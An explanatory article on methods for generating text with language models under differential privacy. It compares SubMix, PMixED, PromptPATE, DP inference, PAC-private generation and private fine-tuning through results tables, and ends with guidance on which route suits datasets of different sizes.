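To keep one 100-token answer at ε = 1, each token can have an ε of only about 0.02. By the earlier calculation for PATE, 100 votes at a total ε of 1 require about 384 teachers, even if 80% of them always agree. That one answer would use the whole privacy budget, so the teachers could not answer a second question.

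Training a student would remove the limit on answers, but the student would need teacher labels for a great many tokens to learn to write. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce the privacy loss from each token or to release fewer tokens.

### Mixing private predictions with a public model's

A language model gives every possible token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. SubMix and PMixED use this randomness for privacy instead of adding noise to votes. Both mix the predictions of models trained on the private data with those of a public model trained without it.

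*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits the private text into parts, divides each part in half, and fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each half. It then produces each token as follows.

1. For each part, compare the predictions of its two models. If they differ, one of them may have memorised something.
2. Find the largest private share at which the two models, each mixed with the public model, still give similar predictions. The share is close to 1 if they agree and close to 0 if they clash.
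3. Average the shares and the predictions over all parts, and draw a token from the resulting mixture.
4. Calculate how much the mixture would have changed without each part, and subtract that from the part's privacy budget. Once any budget runs out, use only the public model.

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, simplified this in PMixED. They split the text into 80 parts and trained an adapter on each, which is a small set of extra weights attached to a shared, unchanged model. Each adapter was 0.11% of the size of GPT-2, so all 80 fitted on one graphics processor. For every token, PMixED selects each adapter with a probability of 3%. It mixes each selected adapter's prediction with the public model's, giving the adapter the largest weight that keeps the Rényi divergence between the mixture and the public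 prediction below a fixed limit. It then averages the mixtures and draws a token from the result. About 9% of the time, it selects no adapter and uses the public model alone.

Both papers measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table gives the results for 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

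| Method | Privacy limit | Public model | Private method | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubMix | Rényi divergence of 2 at order 2 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 20.0 |
| PMixED | ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 38.6 | 32.0 | 25.1 |

SubMix keeps 61% of the improvement from fine-tuning, compared with 49% for PMixED, but its privacy guarantee is weaker. Its limit depends on how much the models disagree on the actual data, and the moment when a budget runs out can also reveal information. Ginart and colleagues therefore call the guarantee operational privacy, a relaxation of differential privacy. Even if it were ordinary RDP, the simple conversion would give an ε of 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

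PMixED sets its limit in advance from the total ε, the number of adapters and the number of tokens, so it has an ordinary differential privacy guarantee. Like PATE, it also protects any person whose text is all in one part of the training data.

Flemings and colleagues report that PMixED's perplexity was 1 point lower than DP-SGD's on WikiText-103 and 3 points lower on a second dataset, even though they gave DP-SGD the easier task of protecting single examples. This is a success for private prediction, which had done worse than private training in earlier comparisons. But when they raised the number of tokens from 1,024 to 8,192, PMixED's perplexity rose by 1.6 points, more than its lead on WikiText-103. A model trained with DP-SGD could have kept generating text at the same ε. With an ε between 2 and 4, PMixED was hardly better than the public model.

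### Prompts as teachers

Large language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. One model can therefore act as many teachers without training, if each prompt contains different private examples.

*Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptPATE, which uses this idea. The teachers' noisy votes label a small set of public texts. The developer then builds several candidate prompts from these labelled texts, picks the one that best reproduces the teachers' labels on other public texts, and releases it as the student, which anyone can use without limit. When used with GPT-3 to sort film reviews into positive and negative, PromptPATE reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 0.147 (by PATE's data-dependent analysis), compared with 95.2% without privacy.

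PromptPATE works well because teachers vote on one label for a whole review, and a prompt needs only a few labels. This avoids most of the difficulty of text, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to generate realistic patient letters.

A family of methods called DP inference does produce text. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version.

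1. Put each of s private examples into its own prompt, with a request for a similar text.
2. Run the model on every prompt. Before turning its predictions into probabilities, a model gives each token a score. Shift the scores so that the highest is c, and raise any score below −c to −c.
3. Average the scores over the prompts, then average the result with the clipped scores from a public prompt that contains no private example.
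4. Draw a token with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a temperature that controls how random the choice is.
5. Add the token to every prompt and repeat until the text ends.

One example can change the final scores by at most c/(2s), so each token has an ε of c/(sτ). With c = 10 and τ = 1, a 100-token text at ε = 1 needs about 490 private examples. The next text can use 490 different examples without raising ε, because each example affects only one text. The number of private examples therefore limits how much text the method can produce. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate in their guide that 1,000 examples can produce about 25 texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10.

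Bhusal and colleagues used such texts as examples in later prompts. They tested Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open model from Google, on three classification tasks and two tasks that involved extracting a detail from a question about films. The table shows accuracy with four examples in the prompt, alongside the accuracy of a 2024 method by Amin and colleagues at the same ε.

| Task | No examples | Real examples | Amin and colleagues, ε = 1 | Bhusal and colleagues, ε = 1 |
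|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 24.8% | 75.3% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Encyclopedia topic | 12.0% | 73.6% | 75.1% | 76.8% |
| Question type | 28.4% | 34.9% | 39.2% | 63.0% |
| Film genre | 29.6% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Film director | 28.8% | 83.1% | 84.5% | 79.9% |

Private synthetic examples were about as useful as real ones, and much more useful on the question-type task. This is surprising because they should contain less information about the private data. Part of the gain may come from what the model already knew, since half of every score comes from the public prompt. A comparison with examples written from the public prompt alone would show how much the private data added, but the main results don't include one. The main results are also averages over only three random draws of examples.

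The new method also produced far less text in another test that asked for film records in a fixed computer format. At ε = 1, it produced about ten records per run, 81% of them valid, while Amin and colleagues' method produced about 94, 74% of them valid.

Using the private prompts only when they matter can produce more text from the same privacy budget. Many tokens are predictable from grammar or general knowledge, so some methods first check privately whether the public model's prediction agrees with the private ones, and generate a private token only if it doesn't. The privacy loss then depends mainly on how much the private data adds to what the public model can already predict.

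### Setting the noise by how much the models disagree

In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani applied PAC privacy to text generation, using 2,064 records, nearly all Wikipedia articles. PAC privacy assumes an attacker who is unsure about the data.

1. Make 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train an adapter for GPT-2 on each subset. Pick one subset at random and keep the choice secret.
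2. For each token, take the public model's 200 likeliest options, and let each of the 128 adapters vote for one.
3. Measure how much the votes vary, giving more weight to subsets that the earlier steps have made more likely to be the secret one.
4. Add noise to the secret adapter's vote according to this variation, and release the token with the highest result.

If all the adapters agree, the vote reveals nothing about which subset is the secret one, so it needs no noise. This happened for 83% of tokens when each adapter voted for its most likely token. When adapters disagreed, they usually proposed only two tokens, and the most popular one was right only slightly more often than the others, so even noise that made the choice almost random had little effect on accuracy.

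At the strictest setting, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a record is in the secret subset has at most a 51.08% chance after seeing a million tokens. The method still kept 74% of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning when the adapters voted for their most likely tokens, and 84% when they drew tokens at random.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani then compared it with PMixED, the closest method with a differential privacy guarantee. They set both methods to limit a membership attacker's success rate to at most 73.1%, which corresponds to ε = 1. The table shows the share of next tokens that each method predicted correctly, under the accounting more favourable to PMixED. The public model predicted 24.4% correctly.

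| Tokens released | PAC-private generation | PMixED |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.9% | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.9% | 24.5% |

PAC-private generation kept 98% of the gain over the public model that it would have had without privacy, at every length. PMixED kept 56% of its own non-private gain at 100 tokens and 3% at a million, by which point it answered 85% of queries from the public model alone. PMixED was at a disadvantage with the small dataset because it has to divide the records among its adapters. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani used their own version of PMixED with at most 32 adapters, whereas the original had 80 and far more text.

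The larger problem is that the two guarantees hide different things. PMixED hides whether an entire part of the data, about 64 articles here, was included, whereas PAC-private generation hides which half of a known pool the trainer picked. All 128 adapters vote, and together they have trained on every record in the pool.

Suppose Jane's record makes 64 adapters vote for a token that no other adapter would choose. In a test that used a planted text to force this situation, the token came out about half the time whether or not the secret subset contained the text, so an attacker couldn't tell whether it did. But if Jane's record had never been in the pool, no adapter would have voted for the token, and it would never have appeared. Differential privacy has to cover this comparison too, and here it could do so only with a δ of about 0.5, which is no protection. The 73.1% limit therefore doesn't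 give PAC-private generation an ε of 1, and its higher accuracy doesn't show that it makes better use of the same guarantee.

### Private training at scale

DP-SGD uses up its privacy budget during training, so the finished model can write any amount of text without using more of it. The largest test of this approach is VaultGemma, which Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in 2025. Wang and colleagues quote Google calling it the most capable differentially private language model in the world. It has one billion parameters and an ε of 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google said it was about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

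VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It is much weaker for someone whose writing fills many sequences, and it gives little protection to a fact that appears in many sequences. But it does cover the pretraining text. Methods that rely on a public model leave that model's pretraining text unprotected, which is part of the dispute over public data.

Most developers can fine-tune an existing language model with DP-SGD instead of training one from scratch, then use it to write synthetic data. The guide by Ponomareva and colleagues describes the usual procedure. The developer puts a short label before each private text, such as the product type and score before a review, and fine-tunes the model to continue from the label. Training only an adapter often gives better text than training all the weights. The developer then gives the model new labels and generates as many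 texts as needed. Any model trained on these texts has the same privacy guarantee, because post-processing doesn't weaken differential privacy.

Published work has used models with seven or eight billion parameters, but smaller models can also work. In a study by Tan and colleagues, a model with 140 million parameters produced text at least as good as that of a privately fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion. The smaller model first learned from public text how to write about given topics. A private count of the topics in the sensitive data then determined how much it wrote about each.

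Most results for private fine-tuning are for texts of up to a few hundred tokens, and the synthetic texts tend to be shorter than the real ones. The unit of protection depends on how the developer splits the text. Training on separate paragraphs instead of whole articles makes a given ε easier to reach but protects each article less.

### Choosing a route

The guide also covers private evolution, a form of voting that needs neither training nor access to a model's scores. A language model first writes a pool of texts without seeing any private data. Each private record votes for the text most similar to it, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts. The model rewrites the winners in several ways, and the process repeats. Each record gets one vote per round, so the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of tokens in the texts.

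| Situation | Route the guide favours | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 5,000 records, or ε below 1 | Private evolution | Written output only |
| A few short texts, needed quickly | DP inference | Scores for every token |
| More than about 10,000 records, with unlimited output | Private fine-tuning | The weights |

Of the three methods, only private evolution works with a closed model that returns only text. However, it can only select and rewrite what the model can already write. Private fine-tuning works much better on unfamiliar material. Private evolution also requires the developer to describe the private data in the prompts well enough to get a reasonable first pool, without looking at the records.

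The guide recommends DP inference mainly for prototypes, because it produces little text. Bhusal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their tasks needed only four short examples. PMixED and PAC-private generation instead suit a company that keeps the model on its own servers and answers a limited number of queries.

A hospital with 200,000 patient letters and its own computers would therefore do best to fine-tune a model with DP-SGD. A hospital with only 2,000 letters should try private evolution first, if the model can already write clinical text.
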